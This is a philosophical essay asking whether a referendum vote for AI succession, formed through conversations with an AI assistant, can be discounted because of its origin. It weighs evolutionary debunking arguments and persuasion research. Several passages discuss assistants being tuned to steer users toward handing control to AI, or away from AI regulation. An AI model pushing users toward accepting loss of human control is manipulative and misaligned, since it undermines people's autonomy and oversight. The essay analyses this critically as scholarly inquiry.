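- In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans and 25% were not at all concerned.
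- In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), based on American surveys from 2021 and 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than people, while 38% supported legal rights for AI that can feel.

These figures suggest that few Americans would welcome succession, but they don't measure how many would. A person could want superhuman AI delayed until it is safe and then be happy to hand the future over to it. Similarly, some of the 25% who were not at all concerned about domination probably think it impossible, which doesn't mean they would approve of it.

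The search turned up no experiment on whether AI changes opinions about succession either. Gallup found that 71% of Americans who use generative AI every day see AI as just another technological advance, compared with 35% of those who never use it. Using AI might make people relaxed about it, but relaxed people may also be more inclined to use it. An experiment can separate these two explanations. *Can AI persuade us that it deserves moral…*, an online study of 400 Americans, is the closest one, and it found that a brief conversation with a language model increased participants' moral concern for digital beings. Kulveit's account of why pro-succession views spread includes such concern. But this concern need not lead people to favor succession, since most people who are concerned about animals don't want to be ruled by them.

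So the causal premise is extrapolated from other subjects, and it could overstate or understate AI's influence. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and most people have probably given succession very little thought. But people may be much more attached to their families' survival than to an opinion about taxation, and no experiment has yet tested whether an AI can overcome an attachment that strong.

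People can also reach pro-succession views without a chatbot. Moravec published *Mind Children* decades before anyone could have a conversation like the citizen's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, that would worship a godhead based on AI. The neighbour therefore can't infer from the citizen's opinion alone that an AI produced it.

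### Which way an assistant would push

The neighbour assumes that any influence the assistant had was towards yes. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Almost all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. An assistant that talks like this presents the loss of human control as a danger, so it is hardly arguing for succession. But the researchers asked for a forecast, and Sutton's case shows that someone can forecast a loss of control and approve of it.

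Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could decide which positions those models will argue for. A company whose leaders look forward to a handover to AI might let its assistant reflect that view, while one worried about its reputation or the danger might train its assistant to defend human control. Many companies publish guidelines for their assistants, but these describe intended behavior, and an assistant may say something different after months of conversation with the same person.

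Researchers could check which way AI assistants lean on succession by asking each one for thousands of essays, speeches and song lyrics on the subject and counting how many are in favour. *IssueBench* (2025) takes a similar approach to 212 political issues, with nearly 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing. One of its examples is a popular model that tends to write negatively about AI regulation, and so might turn its users against regulation.

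If assistants mostly defend human control, a year of conversation with them would tend to produce votes against AI succession, and the neighbour's rule would discount those rather than votes for it.

### From an average to one voter

Even if the policy experiments carried over perfectly to succession, the neighbour would still have to get from an average effect to a claim about one citizen. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI. The share was about 16 percentage points lower after talking to a human persuader, which suggests a figure of roughly 32%.

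Suppose that 48 of 100 opponents of succession support it after talking to an AI, and that 32 would have supported it after talking to a human persuader instead. The neighbour picks one of the 48 and says that only the AI could have changed this person's mind. If the AI persuades everyone the human would have persuaded, plus 16 more, the neighbour is right about only those 16, a third of the 48.

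The proportion could be higher, though. The AI may have failed to persuade some people whom a human would have convinced, in which case more of its 48 converts needed the AI. It is possible that a human would have convinced none of the 48, since 48 and 32 add up to only 80 out of 100 people. So the true figure is anywhere from a third to all of them. The researchers cannot narrow it down from these numbers, because nobody can have a first conversation about the same issue with both an AI and a human.

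The proportion of people who needed the AI to change their minds also depends on the alternative to the assistant. It would probably be higher if the alternative were a year in which nobody raised the subject, since many people won't change their minds until somebody gives them a reason to. The citizen began with no opinion and could have got one from a book or a relative. The neighbour would do better to look at evidence about the citizen in particular, such as the record of the conversations, what else the citizen was reading, and whether the opinion appeared before or after the assistant first mentioned succession.

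An average effect is much better evidence about the referendum as a whole than about any one voter. Suppose 49 voters in 100 would have chosen succession anyway, and conversations with assistants raised this to 51 without turning anybody against it. The assistants would have decided the result, but 49 of the 51 yes voters would have voted yes without them. Accusing any particular one of them of voting yes because of the assistants would almost certainly be wrong.

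## How the argument reaches the wish to survive

Suppose the neighbour shows that the citizen would never have favoured AI succession without the assistant. The citizen can accept this and ask where the neighbour got the belief that humanity ought to survive. The causal premise looks easier to defend for that belief, because animals that did not care whether they lived would have left few descendants, whereas nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot can talk people into favouring succession.

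The philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each based an argument about values on facts of this kind. The wish to survive comes up because natural selection would so clearly favour it, though neither philosopher was trying to discredit it in particular.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgements that people make in almost every culture. The first on her list is that if something would help you survive, that is a reason in its favour. She also lists the judgements that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who treats you well deserves good treatment in return.

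She then asks why people do not believe the opposite. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs and seek out their predators, and if they saw kinship as a reason to do harm, they would attack their own young. They would soon die out, and their outlook would disappear with them. The judgements people make are the ones we would expect if this explanation were right. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards protecting themselves, helping their offspring and returning favours.

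Street thinks that selection shaped these judgements indirectly, by working on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, long before anyone had the language to call this a duty. People later endorsed many of these tendencies on reflection. She calls the evolutionary story speculative and is sceptical of its details, but thinks its outlines are certain enough to be worth exploring.

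Street argues against realism about value, her name for objectivism. A realist has to explain how the values that selection favoured relate to what is good independently of anybody's attitudes. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people ended up valuing the right things. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp what was really good. Street rejects this on scientific grounds, because creatures that valued their lives would have outlasted those that didn't, whether or not their lives had any value.

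### Joyce's pill

Joyce's argument is about morality. On his account, humans benefited from cooperating, but the rewards of cooperation are often distant and those of cheating are immediate. People who feel that cheating is *wrong*, and not just unwise, resist the temptation more reliably, so selection favoured a moral sense. This explanation of why people believe in right and wrong doesn't assume that anything is right or wrong.

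*On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009) describes an example about Napoleon that Joyce uses to support his argument. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and another that he won. Joyce claims that someone who discovers she has taken the first pill should begin to doubt that Napoleon lost. Her belief is true, but the pill would have produced it even if he had won.

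He concludes that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs one way or the other. According to the lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), he gives further reasons to think these beliefs are probably false. But he would let people go on talking about right and wrong, treating morality as a useful fiction.

Joyce's argument covers less of the neighbour's outlook than Street's does. He thinks that only moral judgements claim to hold independently of anybody's attitudes. So his argument would apply to the neighbour's belief that it would be *wrong* to let humanity die out, but not to the plain wish to go on living. Street's would apply to any judgement that survival is really worth pursuing.

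The citizen can now put the reply at full strength:

1. If an off-track process explains a person's belief that something is good, that belief is unjustified.
2. Natural selection explains the neighbour's belief that it would be good for humanity to survive.
3. Natural selection is off-track about what is good.
4. So if the neighbour discounts the citizen's belief because of its origin, the neighbour must discount this belief too.

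The neighbour could answer that survival *is* good, so selection pushed people towards the truth. Derek Parfit said much the same about pain and about the well-being of our children, and Ronald Dworkin suggested that we might simply count ourselves lucky. But the citizen could likewise answer that succession is good, and that the assistant luckily pushed them towards the truth. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that it is reasonable to make some assumptions about moral truth when answering Joyce. The neighbour would still need to explain why we may assume that humanity ought to survive but not that AI ought to replace it.

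### Kahane on where the debunking stops

People who use evolution to attack other people's values often don't apply the same argument to their own. Kahane's example is a group of arguments for utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Joshua Greene, one of the philosophers he discusses, asks whether people can comfortably ignore starving children far away if they do so only because their ancestors never met anyone far away. Greene finds this uncomfortable and thinks people should care about distant children too.

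Kahane points out that people could be consistent by caring about all children or about none. If evolution counts against anything here, it counts against caring for nearby children, since that is the attitude it explains. An egoist could use this to recommend looking after oneself, but selection explains self-concern at least as easily, so the argument would count against self-concern too.

Extending an evolved concern by reasoning does not justify it either. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. Someone tells him there is nothing special about his backyard, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. The criticism is fair, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too.

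Kahane concludes from this that the targeted use of evolutionary debunking arguments is incompatible with the global argument of Joyce and Street. Someone who uses evolution to argue against one value must first explain why the same reasoning doesn't undermine them all, and most explanations would also defeat the original argument. If evolution tracks the truth about value, or if there is no independent truth about value to track, neither the targeted nor the global argument works.

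The remaining option is to say that evolution explains only some of our values. Kahane takes this seriously, because values vary so much between cultures that a simple evolutionary explanation of all of them is very implausible. But he expects that evolution would still explain very many of them, perhaps including the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad. The values it didn't explain would be stranger than utilitarianism, and he speculates that they would be closer to Nietzsche's.

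The incompatibility doesn't apply directly to the neighbour, who blames an assistant rather than evolution and can consistently say that one process is off-track and the other is not. But Kahane also says that anyone who cites an off-track influence on an opponent should at least rule out that "this or a similar influence" shaped their own view. The citizen can ask the neighbour to do this, though the two still have to settle whether natural selection is similar to a chatbot in the relevant way.

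### If every value goes

The objection can mean that the neighbour's argument leads to scepticism about all values. If we discount every value that has an off-track origin, and evolution is off-track, then we must also discount the value of survival, along with kindness, fairness and the badness of pain.

Joyce can recommend keeping morality as a fiction because he thinks people still have ordinary reasons, based on what they want, to do so. But on Kahane's account, if every claim about reasons is a claim about independent facts, the global argument discredits those claims as well. Nobody could then justifiably believe there was a reason to do anything, including a reason to vote either way in a referendum.

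Most people will take this as a sign that something in the argument is wrong, as the daughter did when her father's case against telephones also ruled out antibiotics. But a sceptic could accept the conclusion, and Kahane says it makes no sense to reject scepticism just because it is unwelcome. One could reply to the sceptic that we know it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, and know this better than any premise about evolution. Kahane allows this as a possible reply, but warns that the feeling of certainty might itself have a debunking explanation.

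Scepticism doesn't help the citizen, because pro-succession views rest on evolved values too. Moravec described future machines as humanity's children, and Sutton hopes people will see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Concern for one's offspring is on Street's list. If selection discredits the neighbour's attachment to real children, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit that attachment when people transfer it to machines.

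### If both sides are equally exposed

The objection can also mean that the neighbour's argument works equally well against the opposing view. Kahane gives the example of Peter Singer, a utilitarian who suspects that people hold some of their views on abortion and euthanasia only because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. Nietzsche would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as a product of the same Judeo-Christian heritage. Richard Ngo made a similar complaint when he remarked that someone could write a post like Kulveit's about the AI safety movement. If people adopt pro-succession views because those views relieve discomfort, others may believe in a coming AI catastrophe because that belief gives them a cause and a community.

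This shows that using an origin against only one side is unfair. It is also compatible with believing in plenty of values, so it doesn't depend on rejecting scepticism. But "equally" may be too strong. Kahane thinks that if we can roughly gauge how much an off-track influence contributed to various beliefs, we should lower our confidence in each in proportion, so two beliefs could both have bad origins and still deserve quite different amounts of confidence.

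The neighbour and the citizen may not be in the same position, because the citizen is also a product of evolution and presumably reached the pro-succession view by combining evolved values with what the assistant said. If the evolutionary argument succeeds, both of their beliefs were unjustified before the assistant said anything, and its influence hardly matters. If the argument fails, evolution gives no reason to doubt the neighbour's belief, but the assistant's influence may still be a reason to doubt the citizen's. So the citizen needs the evolutionary argument to succeed, but its success would leave the citizen's own view unjustified as well.

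This does not make the neighbour right. Nobody has shown that the assistant was off-track, and the neighbour's belief also has causes other than evolution.

### If the rule falls under itself

Finally, the objection can mean that the neighbour's argument undermines itself. The neighbour believes that an outside origin discredits a belief, but that belief also came from outside, perhaps from a parent or a philosophy class, so by the same rule the neighbour should give it up.

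A more careful rule, which discredits only beliefs from off-track processes, avoids this quick refutation but may also fail. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova considers an argument against all our beliefs about reasons, including reasons for belief. People treat the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat as a reason to expect the next one to, and selection can explain why. If that explanation discredits our beliefs about what counts as evidence, it also discredits the belief that a bad origin is evidence of error, and we lose the standards we need to follow the argument. Vavova's rule of thumb is that a debunking argument can be stronger the less it tries to debunk.

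*Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), a blog post defending moral realism, applies the point to the careful rule itself. Abstract philosophical truths do not cause anything, so whatever leads a person to accept the rule would have done so even if the rule were false. By the rule's own standard, people should therefore give it up.

One commenter was not prepared to do without it, and described meeting a wobbly man in a pizza queue who had seen the end of the world in a vision. The commenter asked why he thought the vision was true. If origins don't matter, the man could have replied that the drugs he was on had no bearing on whether his belief was justified. The blogger answered that the drugs were irrelevant, and that the belief was unjustified because the world is very unlikely to end tomorrow and a vision is poor evidence that it will. This seems right about the man in the queue, but people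 disagree much more about how likely it is that succession would be good, so the blogger's approach would not help the neighbour much.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, thinks that when a debunking argument undermines itself, this doesn't help the beliefs it attacks. He imagines a man, Eric, who forms opinions on several difficult moral questions and then learns that someone has given him a drug that distorts all reasoning about values and evidence. Eric decides to give up the new opinions. According to the self-undermining objection he should not, because the drug also casts doubt on his reasoning for giving them up. But it would be absurd for Eric to go back to trusting his moral opinions on discovering that his judgement is even worse than he thought. He should suspend judgement about all of it.

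Koon also doubts that the argument against morality carries over so easily to our standards of evidence. Many scientists think moral instincts evolved to help people cooperate, but hardly anyone has studied how our standards of evidence evolved. And the objection is a problem only for people who think these standards are independent of human minds. Debunkers who think people create these standards through their attitudes or practices can keep using them.

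If Koon is right, the self-undermining objection may stop the neighbour from relying confidently on the rule, but it gives the citizen no reason to trust the belief in succession.

All three versions of the objection refute a neighbour who says that an outside origin is enough to discredit a view, because that rule would discredit every view, apply to both voters, or discredit itself. None of them answers a narrower complaint, such as that the assistant lied, or gives anybody a reason to think that succession would be good.

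### Whether selection favours the species

"The wish to survive" can mean the wish that oneself, one's descendants or humanity will go on living. In the reply, the citizen treats these as a single wish with a single evolutionary explanation. Street's list of evolved judgements supports the wishes about oneself and one's family, but nothing on it concerns the species.

It is hard to see how selection could have directly favoured the wish for humanity to continue. Selection depends on some individuals leaving more descendants than others. If one early human cared about the survival of all humans and another cared only about her own children, the first would have gained no advantage, since any benefit to the species would have gone to both families. For most of prehistory, probably nobody had the idea of a human species that could end.

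Still, a wish for humanity to continue could come from the other two. If I want my grandchildren to live and have grandchildren, and most people want the same for theirs, then what we want together requires humanity to continue for a long time. The neighbour may be voting no for the sake of a particular four-year-old. Someone can also start by caring about family, notice that other people's children matter just as much, and come to care about people who will be born in a thousand years.

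Culture probably did much to extend the wish to survive from oneself to humanity. It encourages people to think of themselves as members of something larger, and it gave them the idea of extinction. Some people never extend the wish that far. In an online discussion, one commenter who disagreed with the case for succession wanted to go on existing personally, but felt no more attached to humans living ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines. Street says that when people's judgements differ, the difference is probably due mostly to factors such as culture or upbringing, not genes. Natural selection therefore explains much of what the two voters have in common, such as not wanting to die, but much less of why they disagree over humanity.

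The evidence about morality points the same way. Joyce cited the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that all children learn early to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions, which would suggest an inborn moral sense. But *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* describes later research that found much more variation. Brazilians judged a sexual act with a shop-bought chicken to be immoral, while Americans thought it disgusting but only unconventional. Some studies found that people learn the distinction as late as their late teens. These studies do not measure anybody's wish for humanity to continue, but they suggest caution about calling a value innate just because most people share it.

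The neighbour gains little by attributing the wish that humanity should continue to culture. The citizen's reply was that evolution *and culture* produced every preference, and Kahane notes that people who distrust nature need not think culture is any better. It also wouldn't help if the wish were an evolutionary accident, because a more random process is even more like tossing a coin. The better defence is that culture passes on arguments as well as habits. If good reasons learned from other people now lead the neighbour to believe that humanity should continue, natural selection doesn't explain the belief in the way the debunking argument requires. But the citizen can use the same defence for beliefs based on good reasons learned from an assistant.

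### If there is nothing independent to track

Both voters have been talking as if the value of succession were objective, so that one of them could be wrong about it whatever either of them felt. Kahane thinks evolutionary debunking arguments have force only against people who believe that value is objective. Bernard Williams, who rejected both utilitarianism and objectivism, had no reason to be impressed by Greene and Singer's arguments. Oddly, this means two people could share the same values and learn the same facts about evolution, and only the one who believed in objective value would have to reconsider.

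Street accepts the consequence and thinks we should reject objectivism. On theories like hers, our attitudes determine what is valuable, so it is unsurprising that evolved creatures value things that are valuable to them. Vavova says that people who hold these theories need not worry about where their values came from. If the neighbour adopts such a theory, they no longer have to defend the origin of the wish to survive, but they also can't complain that the assistant led the citizen away from the truth about what is good.

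A person could still be mistaken on such a theory. In one version Street describes, I have a reason to do something if I would judge that I do after bringing all my judgements into balance. A man may feel sure that he should never speak to his brother again, although everything else he cares about counts against it. He would be wrong by his own standards, whatever caused the quarrel. The neighbour could likewise argue to the citizen that succession would destroy things the citizen cares about more. The citizen could argue back in the same way, and where their values came from would not affect who won the argument.

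The neighbour could still try to debunk the citizen's beliefs about plain facts, and Street's theory does not rule out objecting to how the assistant obtained a vote.

### Hardwired loves and induced cravings

In a similar exchange online, one opponent of AI succession admitted that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objected because she preferred her own kind, a preference she described as hardwired by biology. She said she preferred her relatives to strangers with similar qualities, and would certainly not have them killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She did not object to humans changing very gradually, if each generation came from the last and approved of the next.

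One person replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and worked very hard to sideline it. People embrace some of their innate drives and struggle against others, so calling a drive innate doesn't settle which kind it is. He added that humans might one day meet artificial beings they love as much as their grandchildren.

Another participant called the comparison misleading because some inherited drives now undermine the other things we want, while we can keep other drives without giving up much. The first critic answered that his preference for humans did conflict with his other goals, because he wanted joy and variety in every kind of mind, and a world with room only for humans would have less of both.

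By this stage, the question was whether a preference for one's own kind fits with the rest of what a person cares about, and it would be the same question if the preference had come from a book. Calling the preference "hardwired" only explained why she had it, though the word had seemed to give it some authority. Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified, with one exception. It undermines the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have had the attitude whether or not it was justified. The neighbour therefore can't cite how common the wish to survive is as evidence that survival is good, though how common it is might still matter when people count votes.

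In 2026, another opponent of succession defended inherited tastes with the example of a forest. Someone offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever people like about forests, but a person walking there prefers real plants. Evolution may well explain this preference, since greenery and birdsong would have been signs to our ancestors of nearby food and an absence of predators, but the calm people feel in a forest is real wherever it came from. Later in the essay, the writer imagined someone arguing that if an AI gave people an intense enough experience they would keep choosing it, so it must be better. He answered that he might become addicted to fentanyl if someone force-fed it to him, but this would be no reason to start injecting it.

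He trusts a love of forests that evolution gave him and rejects a craving that a drug would give him, although he chose neither. The two differ in ways that do not depend on which one he likes, so this need not be special pleading. Loving forests leaves the rest of a person's life intact, whereas an addiction tends to crowd out everything else the person cares about. The drug would also be forced on him. A love of forests beaten into a child would be suspect for the same reason, and a craving that arose naturally could still ruin a life.

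Those differences would not count against every preference that an AI gives people. If the citizen still loves friends and family, keeps up old interests and has come to favour succession through voluntary conversations, the citizen's wish is more like the love of forests than the craving. A commenter who defended succession described a similar case to the writer, in which people decades from now might know AIs so compassionate and wise that they would rather have the AIs as descendants than have children. The commenter asked why someone who expects to come to believe this correctly should not believe it now. The commenter specified that nobody would have tricked people or got them addicted, so even this defender of succession thought that some ways of acquiring the preference would undermine it.

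## When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Someone who discounted every belief with an outside cause would have no beliefs left. We need a rule that identifies which causes are reasons for doubt and gives the same answer whichever voter applies it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes such a rule for beliefs, and begins with a philosopher who worried about how his education had influenced his own.

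In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what they mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

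Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences have affected nearly everyone's opinions about religion, morality and politics, so they can't all be reasons for doubt, or hardly anyone would be rational about these subjects. But some clearly are, as when a man learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Dworkin's advice to count oneself lucky would let this man keep his belief and conclude that he was lucky the hypnotist gave him a true one.

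### A possible error and a probable one

Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data seem to show overwhelmingly that they do, so she buys a puppy for her grandmother, who hates animals. At home she finds an email in which the experimenters explain that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues. The cues primed them to read the data in a particular way, and all of them reached the conclusion the cues favoured. The experimenters won't reveal which video she watched.

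The participant can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that she saw that it does, and that she must therefore have been in the lucky half. The experimenter, however, may use the same argument to dismiss the thought that somebody primed her. Somebody could have primed either woman, but only the participant has evidence of an even chance that somebody did.

Vavova illustrates the same difference with a brain in a vat, which a machine feeds with false experiences. If a friend remarks that the two of you might be brains in vats, you have no more reason to worry than you did yesterday. But suppose the friend confesses to having tossed a coin the day before to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and refuses to say how it landed. The confession makes it probable, rather than merely possible, that you are in error.

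Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from such cases. It holds that, to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something, they must revise their confidence in it accordingly, as far as they can. Being mistaken here includes being biased, unreliable or overconfident, as well as believing something false. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for that belief. The participant's reply fails because it relies on the claim that the email called into question.

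The principle leaves open how much to revise a belief and in which direction. Someone who doesn't know which way an influence pushed them can't correct for it by leaning the other way, and may only be able to become less sure.

On Vavova's account Cohen should probably worry. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, even after his years at Oxford. If there is a fact about the distinction, either the Oxford students or the Harvard students are wrong about it, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard students. He would have more reason to trust his view if he knew, say, that Harvard's leading critic of the distinction, W. V. Quine, was charismatic and that Oxford's A. J. Ayer was dull. Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher whatever the arguments were, and Cohen could say so without assuming that the distinction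 is sound.

Vavova rejects a stricter rule, on which people must also lose confidence whenever they *lack* independent reason to think they are right. Nobody has independent reason to think they aren't a brain in a vat, so the stricter rule leads to scepticism about nearly everything. The neighbour can't show that natural selection is a reliable source of values without relying on values that natural selection helped to produce. Under the stricter rule, that would be enough to undermine the belief that humanity ought to survive, whereas under Vavova's principle the citizen has to provide evidence of a mistake.

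### Whether the worry is really about disagreement

The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubted that a belief's origin matters in its own right. He thought that worries about origins depend on something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people who know all the arguments reject the distinction. White tested the idea on a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. He granted that Cohen should still worry, but argued that any plausible explanation of why leads back to disagreement.

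If White is right, the neighbour doesn't need to mention the assistant. Thoughtful people oppose AI succession and a few favour it. That gives both voters a reason to be less sure, which the citizen would be happy with.

Vavova replies that someone could always have disagreed, so White would have to explain why merely possible dissenters are worrying in Cohen's case and not in every other. She adds that disagreement often has nothing to do with influence. If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, one of them has probably made a mistake. An influence can also be worrying when nobody disagrees, as it would be if a dictator had brainwashed the whole population. She concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influence are separate kinds of evidence of error, though one often alerts people to the other.

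The dictator example also applies to the referendum. Suppose assistants had won over the neighbour and everyone else, so that the vote for succession was unanimous. There would be no disagreement left to worry about, but the complaint about the assistants would be just as strong.

Another way to dismiss the worry is to say that the same evidence can make more than one opinion reasonable, so the citizen needn't mind that a year in the library might have led to a different one. Vavova answers that people can still fall short of their own standards. A citizen who believes in hearing both sides, and then finds that the assistant's summaries left out the critics' best points, has reason by that standard to doubt the resulting opinion.

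### The principle applied to the two voters

To test the citizen's belief, we have to set aside the belief itself and everything the assistant offered in support of it. We can still use other evidence, including the experiments showing that language models can argue persuasively for either side, sometimes with false claims. If the citizen learned that the makers had told the assistant to promote succession, that would be a good independent reason to think the belief unreliable.

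Nobody has told the citizen that the assistant had such instructions, and the mere possibility that it did is like the experimenter's chance of having been primed. But companies do shape what their assistants say, so the citizen's position is somewhere between the experimenter's and the participant's. There is no known coin toss, though, and the models that researchers have asked mostly treat loss of human control as a danger. For now, the principle therefore supports only a modest loss of confidence. Evidence that could change this exists in the record of the conversations and the assistant's instructions, which the neighbour could ask to see.

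Some of what the assistant said may also be good grounds for the citizen's belief. White's paper opens with his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a reason for it. Likewise, if the assistant told the citizen something true about AI that the citizen has since checked, that information both caused the citizen's belief and is a reason for it.

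The belief that it is good for humanity to survive needs the same treatment. Vavova considers a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set that belief aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by, so her principle does not tell him to revise it. It is doubtful that the belief in humanity's survival has the same protection, because people can set it aside and still think that suffering is bad and that promises matter. They can then use those beliefs to ask whether selection or culture has misled them about the future of the species.

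It is hard to say what evidence of that would look like. The priming experiment had a second group who saw the same data without the cues, but we have no intelligent creatures untouched by selection whose values we could compare with ours. Vavova says only that we "might" have evidence of a harmful influence if we learn that evolution gave us a belief because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Unless someone can show that selection tends to produce wrong answers to such questions, the neighbour may keep the belief.

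So the neighbour can treat the two beliefs differently without special pleading, as long as there is real evidence against the assistant. The same rule applies to both beliefs, so the neighbour would have to concede if similar evidence turned up on the other side.

A critic could still find this too lenient, because the neighbour benefits from nobody being able to run the experiment. The principle also helps least where an influence has gone furthest. A child whose only teacher from infancy was one assistant, and whose every belief rests on its word, would be like the Cohen of the upside-down pyramid. The child would have no independent grounds for assessing their beliefs, and so no reason under the principle to doubt that succession is good. Vavova would say that the principle doesn't justify the child's belief either, since she meant it for local errors and left total error as a separate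 problem. That is a fair answer, but it means her principle works much better for a citizen who had a life before the assistant than for one who didn't.

### What an endorsement is worth

Vavova's principle is about what believers should do with their own beliefs. An onlooker instead has to decide how much to learn from the fact that someone else holds a belief. The figures in the following example are invented.

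Suppose that, without anyone trying to influence them, 60% of people would endorse succession if it were good and 20% would endorse it if it were bad. An endorsement is then three times as likely if succession is good, so hearing one should triple the odds that it is. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that succession is good, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

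Now suppose an AI talks to everybody and persuades three quarters of those who would otherwise have said no, whether succession is good or bad. If succession is good, the AI persuades 30 of the 40 people in every hundred who would have refused, and 90% endorse it. If succession is bad, the AI persuades 60 of the 80, and 80% endorse it. An endorsement is now only 1.125 times as likely if succession is good as if it is bad, so it raises the same onlooker's confidence that succession is good from 20% to about 22%.

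Suppose that 95% of people would endorse the survival of humanity whether or not it is good, which is roughly what Street's account of evolution would lead us to expect. An endorsement is then equally likely in both cases, so hearing one should not change an onlooker's confidence that humanity's survival is good.

| | Endorse it if it is good | Endorse it if it is bad | Effect of one endorsement on the odds |
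|---|---|---|---|
| Succession, no AI influence | 60% | 20% | Multiplied by 3 |
| Succession, after the AI | 90% | 80% | Multiplied by 1.125 |
| Survival of humanity | 95% | 95% | No change |

A neighbour who discounts the citizen's endorsement on these grounds must also discount their own, which on these figures is worth slightly less. That result depends on my choice to set the survival figures equal, when I could have set them slightly apart.

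An endorsement is evidence that something is good to the extent that people would give it more often if the thing were good than if it were bad. A year of conversations with an AI can make people equally likely to endorse something either way, and so can millions of years of natural selection.

Anyone who can examine the citizen's reasons directly should do that instead of counting the endorsement.

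An AI that pushes everyone towards endorsing succession makes endorsements much weaker evidence that succession is good, but each refusal remains as informative as before. Without the AI, 40% of people refuse succession if it is good and 80% if it is bad, so a refusal halves the odds that it is good. After the AI has persuaded people, the figures are 10% and 20%, and a refusal still halves the odds. If the AI instead talked three quarters of the supporters out of their view, 15% would endorse succession if it were good and 5% if it were bad. Each endorsement would still triple the odds, while refusals would be very weak evidence.

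Counting many votes doesn't solve the problem unless somebody knows how persuasive the AI was. If 90% vote yes, succession may be good, with 60% in favour beforehand and three quarters of the doubters converted by the AI, or it may be bad, with only 20% in favour beforehand and seven eighths of the doubters converted.

### Beliefs that suit the believer

Some beliefs are suspicious because they suit the believer's interests so well. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, imagines a billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft, and a socialist politician, close to the trade unions, who has decided that the trade barriers the unions want do not harm the world's poor. His third example is a conservative judge who sets her politics aside to find the original meaning of each statute, and always finds a meaning that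 agrees with her politics. All three are sincere and have respectable arguments.

Worsnip thinks they should be less confident than they are, for these reasons:

1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it, meaning that a wish to reach the conclusion biased the way the person handled the evidence.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
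3. People who get evidence that one of their beliefs is irrational should become less confident in it.

The first premise rests on psychological research that finds motivated reasoning on many topics, among people of different politics and levels of education. Without motivated reasoning, the billionaire's convenient opinion would be a coincidence, and the judge's long run of congenial rulings would be a much bigger one. The second premise has exceptions, since a biased search can reach the right answer by chance, but the reasoner usually can't tell when it has.

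Philosophers mostly dispute the third premise. Some hold that the billionaire should simply ask whether his arguments are good, and keep the belief if they are. Worsnip replies that the billionaire will check the arguments with the same biased judgement he used to accept them. A perfect reasoner could ignore evidence of bias, but people who reason imperfectly need it.

Worsnip's view gives Kulveit a better argument about pro-succession views than the one he made, which relied on Kahane's causal premise and could not establish it. It requires only *some* evidence of bias. When someone who builds powerful AI comes to believe that being replaced by it would be a triumph, that is some evidence of bias. This supports only the weaker conclusion that the builder should be less confident in the belief, which may still be true.

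The argument is weak against the citizen, who doesn't work in AI and has nothing obvious to gain from being replaced. It is stronger against the neighbour, because few beliefs are more convenient for a human than the belief that humans ought to survive. But the neighbour can reply that, on most theories of value, the fact that people want to live is part of what makes it good that they do. An influence that bears on the truth of a belief is not irrelevant in Vavova's sense. The billionaire has no such reply, because his wish to keep his money has no bearing on whether taxation is theft.

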